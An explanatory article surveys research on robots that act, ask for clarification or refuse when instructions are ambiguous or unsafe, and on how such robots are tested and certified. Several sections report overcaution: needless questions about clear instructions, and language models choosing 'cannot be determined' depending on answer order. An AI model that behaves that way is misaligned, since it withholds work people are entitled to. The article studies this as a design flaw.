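Even in the microwave example, it isn't clear that the robot needed to ask. Its best guess, the plastic bowl, would have been safe, and a robot that knew metal was dangerous wouldn't need to ask. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) treats the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl as an instruction that becomes clear once the robot considers safety. With a steel, a plastic and a ceramic bowl, the robot should rule out the steel one and ask about the other two. The paper also includes instructions that are clear but unsafe, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave".

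The method gives the language model worked examples to reason from. For each of 400 training tasks, people mark the valid actions and the model explains why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three most similar tasks and shows the model their explanations, so that it can reason about the new case in the same way. The model can then name the valid actions directly, or conformal prediction can select them using the scores the model gives each action.

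Liang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household instructions, described in text. They argue that the overall rate of asking is a misleading measure, because a robot ought to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. They therefore also counted questions about clear instructions and mistakes made without asking:

| Method | Asked | Asked when the instruction was clear | Wrong when it didn't ask | Listed exactly the valid options |
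|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Prompting the model for a list of options | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective planning without it | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

The second and third methods asked equally often, but the second was wrong much more often when it acted without asking. The last method asked more often than either, but never when the instruction was clear.

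Comparing the error rates of KnowNo and introspective planning with conformal prediction takes some care, because KnowNo acted without asking on 22.5% of instructions and the other method on 37%. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives wrong actions on about 8% of all instructions for both. Reasoning about the examples seems to have removed more needless questions than mistakes. Each method in the table chose an unsafe action without asking between one and five times in 200, which is too few to rank them.

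The best method in the table is the only version of introspective planning without a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds options to reach its target rate, and the extra options can make the robot's question worse. A designer therefore has to choose between a guarantee that holds on average and better results on one test. Liang and colleagues warn that their method can't separate different kinds of uncertainty and might not be safe enough for critical systems.

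### Putting a price on each mistake

A more direct answer to the problem of harm is to give the robot a table of costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, does this for three responses (act, ask or refuse) and four kinds of instruction:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability that an instruction is of each kind (clear, ambiguous or dangerous) and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose it is 90% sure that an instruction is clear. If the remaining 10% is the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.5 for acting and 0.9 for asking, so the robot acts. If the remaining 10% is the chance that it is dangerous, the expected loss is 2.0 for acting and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. To act, the robot must be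 more than 5/6 (83%) sure that the instruction is clear when the only risk is ambiguity, and more than 18/19 (95%) sure when the risk is harm.

To estimate the probabilities, the software has a language model classify the instruction ten times and combines the results with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk. The classifications alone are too coarse. Every instruction classified as clear all ten times gets the same estimate, based on how often such unanimous results are right, and therefore the same decision. For two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, a robot relying on the classifications alone never carried out a clear instruction.

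The full method had an average cost of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57–0.83 for three simpler approaches, one of which included the costs in the model's prompt. It also carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, although the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. When Derner applied it unchanged to a factory cell and a mobile robot, its cost was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, but never significantly higher.

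The tests used three small models to make decisions on written instructions, without a robot, and each decision took eleven model outputs instead of one. The penalties also reflect the designer's preferences rather than measurements. A penalty of 20 for an unsafe action may suit a robot that handles towels, but a robot that handles knives needs a much larger one.

### Asking for an explanation or a lesson

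A person's answer helps only if the robot can carry it out. For example, a robot might ask whether a block should go in the left hole or the right one, hear "left", and then drop the block because it has never learned to reach that hole.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, present a method that separates these problems. They call it UPS, for *uncertainty-aware policy steering*:

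1. A learned policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A *world model*, which predicts what the cameras would see, plays out each sequence.
3. A VLM describes each outcome in words, and the software merges duplicates and adds "none of the above".
4. A VLM scores the descriptions against the instruction, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones.

If only one movement is left, the robot performs it. If several options are left, it asks the person what they mean. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over the controls and show it how, then learns a small correction to its policy.

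In the paper's example, a robot has to put a block into a hole. When the instruction is "the hole in the back left corner", one outcome scores 0.83 and the robot acts. When it is "my dominant-hand side hole", two holes score 0.42 and 0.39, so the robot asks whether the person wants left or right. When the person wants the front left hole, which none of the robot's movements reach, "none of the above" scores 0.87, and the robot needs to be taught how to reach it.

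VLMs are often too confident for this to work well, especially when the policy offers only one kind of movement. If all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, a VLM tends to approve it because nothing else is on offer. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the person might want before it judges the movements:

P(option) = Σ P(option | intent) × P(intent | instruction)

Suppose the model estimates a 10% chance that the person is left-handed. None of the proposals would suit a left-handed person, so "none of the above" now gets a probability of about 10% instead of almost zero.

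The researchers tested the method on a real arm with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions for each of two tasks:

| Version | Cup into a bin: clear / ambiguous | Block into a hole: clear / ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% |
| VLM picks a movement, never asks | 80% / 50% | 65% / 40% |
| UPS with questions | 85% / 65% | 70% / 55% |
| UPS with questions and lessons | 90% / 80% | 75% / 70% |

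Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points in both tasks and by 30 points in simulation. Each 15-point gain is only three more successes in 20 attempts, so either could be luck, but gains in all three tests are more convincing. The lessons then produced a similar further gain on the real arm, which talking alone would not have achieved.

UPS also took up less of people's time. In the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request. The researchers counted each question as a single step, which favors a method that asks questions. They also assume that the world model predicts outcomes correctly and that the VLM describes them correctly. If the world model predicts that the block will go in when it would actually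 jam, the robot will go ahead without asking and jam it.

### A kitchen test with matched pairs

A good test of whether a robot asks when it should needs to include clear instructions that closely resemble the ambiguous ones. Otherwise a robot could score well by asking whenever a sentence looks unusual. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. One task asks the robot to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous version says only "a mug", and the kitchen also has a glass one.

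They sort the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know:

- *Preferences* (42%): only the person can say which mug she wants, so the robot should ask.
- *Common sense* (42.5%): the robot should work out for itself that it can toast bread in a toaster.
- *Safety* (15.5%): the robot should know that a plate for the microwave has to be microwave-safe. A needless question is more forgivable here.

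They compared KnowNo with two other methods that use conformal prediction. LAP also considers whether each action is possible, and LofreeCP samples many answers instead of reading the model's internal probabilities. A fourth method, Binary, simply has the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain". The table shows how often a robot would have asked:

| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
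|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, every model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good robot would ask 100% of the time under preferences and close to 0% under clear tasks. In every row, the two rates are almost the same, so a robot that asked at random, at the same overall rate, would have done about as well. The model and method affected how often the robot asked but not how well it chose when to ask.

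KnowNo did much better on its own data. When Ivanova and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 on the original kitchen instructions, it asked in 85% of cases and succeeded in 79%, roughly matching the original results. On AmbiK, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 never asked. The original scenes contain three or four objects and call for one action, while AmbiK's kitchens average about 23 objects and its plans about seven actions. The GPT models also tend to assign nearly all the probability to their first choice, which leaves KnowNo with only one option and therefore no reason to ask.

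KnowNo's sets with GPT-4 contained only 2–9% of the keywords that described the intended action, although the target success rate was 80%. These results don't necessarily count against conformal prediction, because calibration can't fix a model that never lists the right action. The test also scored answers by matching keywords, which may have missed some correct ones.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Ivanova and colleagues report that KnowNo with GPT-4 kept more options for the ambiguous task than for its clear counterpart in 16% of pairs. By their definitions, KnowNo should have asked a question in each of those cases, but its reported rate of asking is zero. The broad result is probably still right, because the pattern holds for methods and models whose figures are consistent. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at telling ambiguous tasks from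 clear ones.

### Instructions in an operating theatre

A surgical robot has good reason to ask about an unclear instruction, because a wrong cut may be impossible to undo. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) had a language model rate each instruction's ambiguity five times, from 0 to 10. One rating came from step-by-step reasoning, and the other four came from checks for unclear words, missing context, incomplete procedures and dangers to the patient. The software then compared the average and spread of the five ratings with those of 40 labelled examples.

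The system treated "Grasp the tissue from the left edge" as clear, but for "Cut the tissue" it asked the surgeon to specify the type of tissue and its location.

The better of two models, Gemma 3 12B, caught 17 of 20 ambiguous instructions and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clear ones. The other, Llama 3.2 11B, caught 16 and wrongly flagged 8. Unlike the methods on AmbiK, both clearly did better than chance. But each caught only three of the five ambiguities that could endanger a patient, and with so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The models were also given only the text, whereas a surgeon who says "cut there" relies on what everybody can see on the screen.

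Most instructions in an operation are probably clear, so flagging even one in five of those would lead to many needless questions. Suppose a surgeon gives 200 instructions and 10 of them are ambiguous. At Gemma's rates, the robot would ask about 8 or 9 of the ambiguous ones and 38 of the clear ones. About four in five of its questions would be needless, and many surgeons would switch it off.

### Too many questions or too few

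People ask for clarification much less often than these robots do. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 11% of exchanges where one person follows another's instructions, and 4% of ordinary conversation. The robot tests contain far more ambiguity than daily life, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a robot would still be tiresome if it asked for clarification on half of all clear instructions, as KnowNo did in the test by Liang and colleagues.

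How much asking is too much depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a person gives a robot 100 instructions, 10 of them ambiguous, and the robot guesses wrong half the time when it doesn't ask about those. A question costs 1 and always gets the right answer. The last column uses Gemma's error rates from the surgical test, so the robot asks 26.5 questions on average and misses 1.5 ambiguous instructions:

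| Cost of one mistake | Never ask | Always ask | Ask when the detector finds ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the wrong mug) | 5 | 100 | 27 |
| 20 (a broken plate) | 100 | 100 | 42 |
| 100 (a ruined microwave) | 500 | 100 | 102 |

An imperfect ambiguity detector is most useful when mistakes are moderately serious. When they are trivial, its few needless questions are a greater burden than the mistakes themselves. When they are very serious, it misses too many ambiguities to be relied on, so the robot might as well ask every time. In surgery, where the penalty for a mistake may be far above 100, a detector with this accuracy can't justify skipping a confirmation before a cut.

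Language models don't seem to make this trade-off by themselves. Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models the choice between acting and asking, with the penalties spelled out. A fourfold change in the penalty for asking didn't affect how often the models asked. Their caution also depended on the order of the answers in the prompt. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, the models chose "cannot be determined" 78–100% of the time when it was last in the list, but only 0–6% of the time when it was first.

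The models could use the answers they got. In the four models with enough data, accuracy rose to 70–81% when they asked, about as high as the simulated person's own 80%. They were worse at deciding when to ask, and Pathak and Krishna recommend that designers base that decision on measured accuracy and the stated downsides of asking and of acting, instead of the model's confidence. This was a simulation with fairly small models, but the advice is easy to follow. A home robot could always confirm before heating a bowl it isn't sure about, never ask which of two identical cups to bring, and use a detector for the plates.

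## What makes a clarifying question easy and safe to answer?

In theory, a robot that has decided to ask should choose the question that rules out the most possibilities, but this only works if the person answers correctly.

### Four cups and two questions

Suppose someone asks for a cup and there are four on the counter, two blue and two green, with one of the blue ones beside the sink. The robot considers all four equally likely. *Information gain* is the amount by which an answer reduces the robot's uncertainty on average:

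information gain = uncertainty before asking − average uncertainty after the answer

Engineers measure this uncertainty, called *entropy*, in bits. For N equally likely cups, it is log₂ N, which gives 2 bits for four cups, 1.585 for three, 1 for two and 0 for one.

- "Blue or green?" always leaves two cups, so it gains 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
- "Is it the one by the sink?" leaves one cup a quarter of the time and three cups the rest of the time, so it gains 2 − 0.75 × 1.585 = 0.81 bits.

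With four cups, a robot that halves the group with each question needs two questions, only slightly fewer than the average of 2.25 for a robot that asks about one cup at a time. With sixteen cups, halving takes four questions, and asking about one cup at a time takes about 8.4 on average.

The better question changes if one cup is already more likely than the others. If the person's pointing makes the cup by the sink 70% likely and each of the others 10%, the robot gains 0.88 bits of information by asking about the sink and only 0.72 by asking about colour.

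These figures hold only if people always answer correctly. Suppose the cups are navy and dark green, the lamp is dim, and people name the wrong colour 10% of the time. With all four cups equally likely again, the robot gains only 0.53 bits by asking about colour, so it should ask about the sink instead. Asking about the sink becomes the better choice once people name the wrong colour more than about 3% of the time.

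### Asking about what people notice

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, combine information gain with a measure of how easily people remember an object's features. Their method works in four steps:

1. A VLM finds the objects that fit the request and lists each one's colour, size, shape, printed text, material and illustrations.
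2. The software calculates the information gain of asking about each feature.
3. It picks the feature with the highest gain. If several tie, it picks the one that people find easiest to remember.
4. The VLM turns that feature into a short question, such as whether the person wants the red, orange or white book.

In the researchers' survey, 1,200 people looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Printed text came first for books and drinks, colour for cups, and shape for stuffed toys, while size came last for everything.

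The researchers then tested the questions on 120 photographed scenes from a university campus. People answered three questions about a scene and ranked them by how easy they were to answer, and the VLM used each answer to pick an object:

| How the VLM chose its question | Picked the right object | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Chose one feature by itself | 73.7% | 1.97 |
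| Information gain, with ties broken by ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |

People found the second kind of question easier than the first, but it led to the right object less often. An easy question doesn't help the robot identify the right object if the answer fits several.

The study doesn't show how much the ease ranking helped, because the researchers didn't test information gain alone. The ranking also only breaks ties, so if size split the four cups two and two and colour split them one and three, the method would ask about size, the feature people remember worst. Reducing each question's gain by its expected error rate, as in the dim lamp example, would avoid this.

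The survey also measured memory, which matters most when someone wants an object they can't see, such as a book in another room. Someone standing at the shelf can compare sizes by looking. The tests used no live robot, and each allowed only one question, in scenes where one good question was enough.

### Look before asking

Terashima and colleagues left out any object that the VLM failed to detect, but a real robot has to deal with those too. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, put a camera on a robot arm's gripper and let a VLM choose between moving the camera, asking a question and selecting an object. They compared this with three methods that only used the first view, in nine tabletop scenes:

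| Method | Right object | Questions | Camera moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an object without asking | 2 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about one object at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Asks the person to choose from a list | 7 of 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Looks first, then asks if necessary | 9 of 9 | 3 | About 30 |

In five scenes, the request was clear but the robot couldn't see a detail it needed, such as a letter on a partly hidden box lid. The two methods that only asked questions got these scenes right, but they made the person check the detail for the robot.

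In two other scenes, the robot had to ask which of three medicines the person wanted. Taking a closer look first improved the question, because the robot could then offer the medicines by name. Without a closer look, one method asked about an object "with a colorful pattern". When the person replied with the name of the medicine, it asked the same question again.

The last two scenes, in which the medicine the person had named was out of view, show how a question can mislead. In one of them, both methods that only asked questions offered boxes from the first view, and the person accepted one even though neither was right. A list of options should therefore always include "or something else".

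Even the best method's score should be read with care. In one medicine scene, the person asked for something to treat stomach and intestinal problems, which could describe either the digestive tablets or the probiotic ones. Liu and Yang counted this as resolved because they defined the right box by the person's answer, but a robot that hands out medicine should still confirm the name.

Looking can also take too long. The robot needed 16 camera moves to tell two volumes of a book apart, while each method that asked needed only one question. If each move took three seconds, the person would wait 48 seconds to avoid one question. A robot should limit its search and then ask if it is still unsure.

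*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system that looks for suitable objects when a request doesn't name one, such as "I want to crack walnuts". It compares what it sees with stored pictures of useful tools. If nothing matches well, it moves closer to a promising area or chooses a place to search, such as a drawer or a fridge.

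In 400 tests on images, AIDE planned correctly in 83% of the computer-generated scenes and 88% of the real ones. When the tool wasn't detectable, it still chose well in 64% and 65% of cases, while the other systems that could search did so in less than 15%. On a real robot, it found a cola in a fridge and tape in a drawer.

AIDE's success rate measures whether the object suits the request, but a suitable object may not be the one the person wants. Water and cola both suit "I'm thirsty", for example.

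AIDE can also ask a person for help after a failure. It has a fast part that works from stored examples and a slower part that reasons about the scene. The slower part alone failed in 65 cases, and human input rescued 27 of them. The fast part alone failed in 94 cases and detected the problem in only 57, which matters because a robot won't ask for help with a mistake it doesn't notice.

### Words the listener can use

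Research on how robots should word their requests began with robots that needed help. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Tellex, Knepper and colleagues had a robot detect that it was stuck and ask a person to fix the problem. The robot estimated how a listener would interpret each possible request and chose one likely to get the right response. One of its requests was "Please give me the white table leg that is on the black table."

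Suppose there are four table legs, two of them white, and only one of the white ones is on the black table. If the listener has to guess among the legs that fit, the wording makes a large difference:

| Request | Chance of getting the right leg |
|---|---|
| "Give me the table leg" | 25% |
| "Give me the white table leg" | 50% |
| "Give me the white table leg that is on the black table" | 100% |

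Tellex and colleagues found that targeted requests made people's help more effective than fixed ones did. But choosing the right request depends on what the listener knows. An engineer would know exactly what "the LiDAR" (a laser distance sensor) means, but most visitors would not.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) used a browser game in which players help a robot by responding to written requests. Some players could see helpful information, such as the names of parts, and others couldn't. On 321 requests that both groups received, the informed players succeeded 76.9% of the time and the others 60.1%. This gap remained even though the people who wrote the requests knew that some readers might lack the information.

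The gap in success between informed and uninformed players was largest when they had to connect parts with invented names such as "Vornak". Uninformed players succeeded more often when requests also described a part's colour or shape. The gap was similar with requests from three language models, where informed players succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed players 57.5%. Players couldn't ask questions back, and the main gap was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each player's overall success. Still, a robot should probably ask an unfamiliar listener for "the short silver bolt" instead of "the M6".

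Sometimes a request is so vague that a robot can't list every possible meaning. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example "Take the thing to the place." Replying "Can you be more specific?" doesn't tell the person what went wrong. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot offer two or three likely meanings and "something else", or say which words were unclear. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) reports that robots do better when they ask about the specific difficulty than when they ask the person to rephrase.

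For a job such as tidying a desk, a picture may help more than another question. In *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026), a model asked where things should go, then generated an image of the result for the person to check. Six people rated how well the image matched their intention at 2.90 out of 5, compared with 1.40 for a model that asked nothing, which is a big improvement but still a mediocre score. The system only produced images, so a robot would also have to check that it could arrange the desk that way.

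### "This one?"

A robot can avoid many wording problems by showing what it means. In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017), a robot held its gripper over an object and asked "this one?" If the person wanted a marker and said no to the first of two, the robot inferred that she wanted the other.

Sixteen people each asked for objects 54 times, using speech and pointing. The table held two identical bowls, two markers and two spoons. Identical objects were far apart and easy to point at for half the people, and only 15 centimetres apart for the rest. The researchers compared a robot that never asked questions, one that always asked at least once, and one that weighed whether each question was worth asking.

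With the objects close together, the robot that asked selectively was right 11.1 percentage points more often than the one that never asked. Across both layouts, it was 2.17 seconds (25%) faster than the one that always asked. Rosen says in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) that a question asked when the robot is already certain "just takes up time".

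With the objects close together, the robot that always asked scored slightly lower than the selective one, although the researchers had expected it to be the most accurate. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers thought speech recognition errors were a likely cause. The recogniser repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", and each extra question added another chance of error. If a robot mishears 5% of answers, it has a 14% chance of mishearing at least one of three answers.

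Never asking could also waste time. When that robot was unsure, it waited, and the person didn't immediately realise that it needed more information, which a short question would have told her.

The robot's questions may also have made it seem more capable than it was. Six of the 16 people thought it understood phrases such as "to the left of the bowl", but it had ignored those words and found the right object by asking.

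### When to ask, and what silence means

A robot should ask questions that a person can answer in her situation. A worker holding a part in place with both hands can say "yes" but can't point, and if a machine is running beside her, a nod may be more reliable than a word. The robot should also ask early if it can, because it's easier to say which mug you want before the robot has picked up a full coffee pot.

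People may also be unwilling to answer. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) cites research showing that bystanders' willingness to help a robot depends on what they are doing, how risky helping seems and how much they trust the robot. Passers-by on a pavement may be less patient with a robot than people who are paid to work with it.

Too many questions can teach people to stop listening. The surgical robot in the earlier example asked roughly four needless questions for every useful one, and a busy surgeon might start saying "yes" to all of them. Whitney and colleagues' robot assumes that people answer truthfully 99% of the time. If it is 60% sure of an object and hears "yes", its confidence rises to more than 99%. But if the person says "yes" to everything, the true probability is still 60%. An automatic "yes" doesn't answer "Plastic or steel?", so for important choices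 that question is safer than "Shall I use this one?"

Silence is harder to interpret. The person may agree, be busy, or not have heard. In Whitney and colleagues' model, silence is equally likely whichever object the person wants, so it doesn't change the robot's belief. This is a sensible default, and a robot that gets no answer still shouldn't heat a bowl that might be metal.

A person who says nothing may still react. The system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025), tested with 28 people, combines unspoken reactions with spoken reports to detect a robot's errors as they happen. A startled look is a good reason for a robot to pause and ask again, but the robot shouldn't treat the absence of one as permission to continue.

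Two people may also give different answers. If the robot gives their answers equal weight, they cancel out and it is as unsure as before. If the question is about a preference, the robot should usually follow the person who made the request. If it is about a fact, such as whether a bowl is metal, the robot should check for itself if it can. But Liu and Yang point out that a person may know something about an object that no camera can see, and their method doesn't handle such conflicts. Until somebody settles the matter, the robot should act on the more cautious answer.

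### A question can sound like consent

If someone tells a robot to punch a student and the robot asks which of two students they mean, it seems willing to punch one of them. Jackson and Williams use this example to explain a risk of clarifying questions. In conversation, people normally ask only for information they need. A robot that wouldn't punch anyone doesn't need to know which student the person meant, so asking implies that it might obey. If the robot then refuses to punch one student, it still hasn't ruled out punching the other.

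In earlier experiments they describe, people who watched such an exchange became more likely to think the robot would find the act permissible, and also rated the act itself as more permissible.

Many robots ask as soon as they detect an ambiguity, and only later check whether the order is acceptable. Jackson and Williams reverse this. Their robot first simulates every possible meaning of the order, removes those that are forbidden or impossible, and replies according to how many are left:

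| Acceptable meanings | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| None | Explains why it can't do any of them |
| One | Says which meaning it assumes, then does it |
| Two or more | Asks about those only |

If someone asks for "the vase" when there is a plastic one and a fragile one that the robot isn't allowed to carry, the robot says it will get the plastic vase but can't get the fragile one.

To test the method, the researchers showed 80 people a video in which an office worker asks a robot to steal the cash box. Half saw the robot ask whether he meant the green box or the red one. The others saw it say that it couldn't steal either box because stealing was forbidden. The second group thought the robot was more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. They also rated the theft as less permissible and were more confident that the robot would judge it the same way.

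The evidence for the effect on people's own moral judgement was the weakest, though still fairly strong. The results were about 19 times as likely if the refusal lowered people's ratings of the theft as if it made no difference. But nobody rated the theft before watching, so the refusal may have strengthened people's objections, or the question may have weakened them. The participants also watched only a scripted video, and they might react differently to a robot in their own office.

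The microwave question from the last section, "Which one, plastic or metal?", likewise implies that the robot would heat the metal bowl. By Jackson and Williams's rule, the robot should instead say that it will heat the plastic bowl and that metal isn't safe in a microwave.

This could go wrong if the robot has overlooked something, such as a third bowl that the person wanted. The researchers accept this risk for ordinary tasks but suggest that the robot ask for confirmation when a mistake would be serious. They also note that if an order has dozens of forbidden meanings and one harmless one, the robot has less reason to assume the person meant the harmless one.

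### Refusing with a reason

Sometimes a robot should refuse an order. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) presented early work on a robot that can reject an order and explain why, and demonstrated it in a simple scenario. Jackson and Williams built their method on later software from the same line of research. Their robot can refuse because an act is forbidden, because it doesn't know how, or because something it needs is missing.

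When a robot explains why it can't follow an instruction, the person has a better idea of what to do next. Suppose a worker tells an arm to press a part into its fixture. If the arm only says "I can't", she may assume it has a fault and look for a way to override it. If it says "I can't, because something is in the fixture", she can check the fixture and may find that her sleeve is in it.

She may also look, see nothing and insist that the fixture is clear. Her order is a go signal, so the arm shouldn't act on it alone. It should measure again and, if its sensor still detects something, tell her where.

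Jackson and Williams cite earlier work in which people liked a robot less when the politeness of its refusal didn't match the seriousness of the request. A worker who has overlooked her sleeve needs a quick warning and would probably resent the reply the robot gave the man who wanted the cash box.

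## How can such a robot be tested and approved?

A factory that buys a robot arm needs evidence that it will halt for a raised palm, ignore a wave to a colleague and ask only useful questions. Engineers can collect that evidence in five main ways:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded images and sounds | How often software misreads thousands of examples | How people react to the robot |
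| Simulation | What the robot does next, including dangerous mistakes | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Hidden human operator | How people signal to a capable robot | Whether the robot's own software would cope |
| Laboratory trials with volunteers | How the whole system works with real people | Rare errors and habits that take months to form |
| Monitoring in use | Rare errors in real work | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

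Recordings suit software that changes often, because every new version can be tested on the same ones. *SafeGesture* uses this method. But recordings don't show how a real worker would react if the robot missed her signal, such as by shouting or stepping back.

Simulation lets a robot make mistakes that would be dangerous on a real bench. The models that Jang and colleagues tested could turn on a simulated stove dozens of times without burning anything. But simulated people do only what the programmers expected people to do.

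In a *Wizard of Oz* test, volunteers believe that the robot acts by itself, while a person in another room watches through its cameras and controls it. The operator can make the robot ignore a signal, while moving slowly and at a safe distance, to find out whether people repeat the gesture or look for the button. Recordings of these tests also show more natural stop signals than posed photographs do. But a human operator understands half-finished gestures that software would miss, so the volunteers may learn to signal in ways that the finished robot can't read.

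Laboratory trials test the real software, usually on a narrow group of people. For example, most of the 66 people whom Islam and colleagues recorded pointing at objects were students, so the recordings provide little evidence about older workers.

Volunteers also can't stand in the path of an arm that may not stop. Virtual reality can partly solve this problem. The Synergist's *NIOSH Proposes Study to Improve Safety of Human-Robot Interaction* describes a plan by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, to have volunteers do simulated warehouse tasks, first with a mobile robot and then with an arm, while motion capture tracks the volunteers' positions. After each task they fill in three questionnaires on how safe they felt, how hard they had to think and how much they trusted the robot. People may behave more boldly around a virtual arm, though,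 because they know it can't hurt them.

Monitoring robots in use can reveal errors too rare to show up in laboratory tests. If 1,000 arms each get five stop signals a shift, a fault that makes them miss one signal in 1,000 causes about five missed stops per shift across the fleet. A laboratory running 300 trials would have a 74% chance of seeing no missed stops. But a robot that fails to detect a signal doesn't record it, so the company would have to look for indirect evidence, such as someone pressing the stop button just after a shout, and have people check random samples of video. Outside reports also help, as in the US regulator's query into Waymo's school-bus fix.

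### What 300 clean trials prove

If a robot misses each stop signal with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When a robot obeys every stop signal in n trials, engineers often calculate the highest miss rate, p, that would still give such a clean result at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, a 95% upper bound on the miss rate that statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the robot may still miss up to 1% of stop signals. For VITA-E, which had 30 clean trials, the bound is about 10%. A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

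The rule understates the possible miss rate when the trials aren't independent. If 66 people each signal ten times and the robot never misses, applying the rule to all 660 trials suggests a miss rate below 0.5%. But a recogniser that fails on a particular person's accent or hand will probably fail all ten times with that person. The rule should then be applied to the 66 people instead, and the robot could still fail with up to 4.5% of people like them.

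Certified safety functions have to be far more reliable. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions from performance level a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The upper figure is one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

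If a recogniser misses 1% of stop signals and receives five in an eight-hour shift, it will miss an average of one every 160 hours, about 6,000 times as often as level d allows. To match level d, it could miss only one signal in 625,000, and proving that would take almost 1.9 million trials without a miss. At one trial a minute, eight hours a day, every day, the tests would take more than ten years.

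This comparison is rough, because many missed signals would hurt nobody. But even if only one miss in a hundred were dangerous, the recogniser's dangerous failures would still be about 60 times too frequent.

Engineers can prove the reliability of a stop button without pressing it two million times. They know from large numbers of identical parts how often a contact or relay fails, and they use two channels so that one fault can't disable the stop. If each channel fails once in 10,000 uses, for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in 100 million uses.

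Nobody can do the same calculation for a learned recogniser, because its errors come mostly from unfamiliar inputs rather than worn parts, and no one can list those inputs in advance. Adding a second recogniser also helps less than adding a second contact. If two recognisers each miss 1% of signals and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same signal only 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each one's misses come from loud noise or a hidden hand that makes both fail at once, both will miss at least 0.1% of signals.

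Retraining also makes old test results less useful, because even models trained the same way can behave differently, as Jang and colleagues found. A manufacturer that updates its software every month would replace each version long before finishing ten years of trials on it.

### What a safety case adds

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the arm on the factory bench, the main claim might be that a worker won't suffer a serious injury even if the arm misreads her. The argument could then go like this:

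1. A certified sensor detects her and stops the arm before she can reach it. The evidence is the sensor's performance level and the measured stopping distance.
2. If she touches the arm anyway, its force stays below the limit for her hand. The evidence is a set of measurements, including some with a dummy hand against the fixture.
3. She can reach a stop button from where she works. The evidence is the layout of the bench.
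4. The gesture recogniser can stop the arm earlier, but none of the first three steps relies on it.

The fourth step makes the recogniser acceptable. The claim still holds if the recogniser misses 1% of signals, so 300 trials are enough to show that it is useful.

A safety case also has to state the conditions under which it holds, such as the lighting, the type of gloves, the tools the arm may carry and the software version. If the factory changes one of them, an engineer has to check the safety case again.

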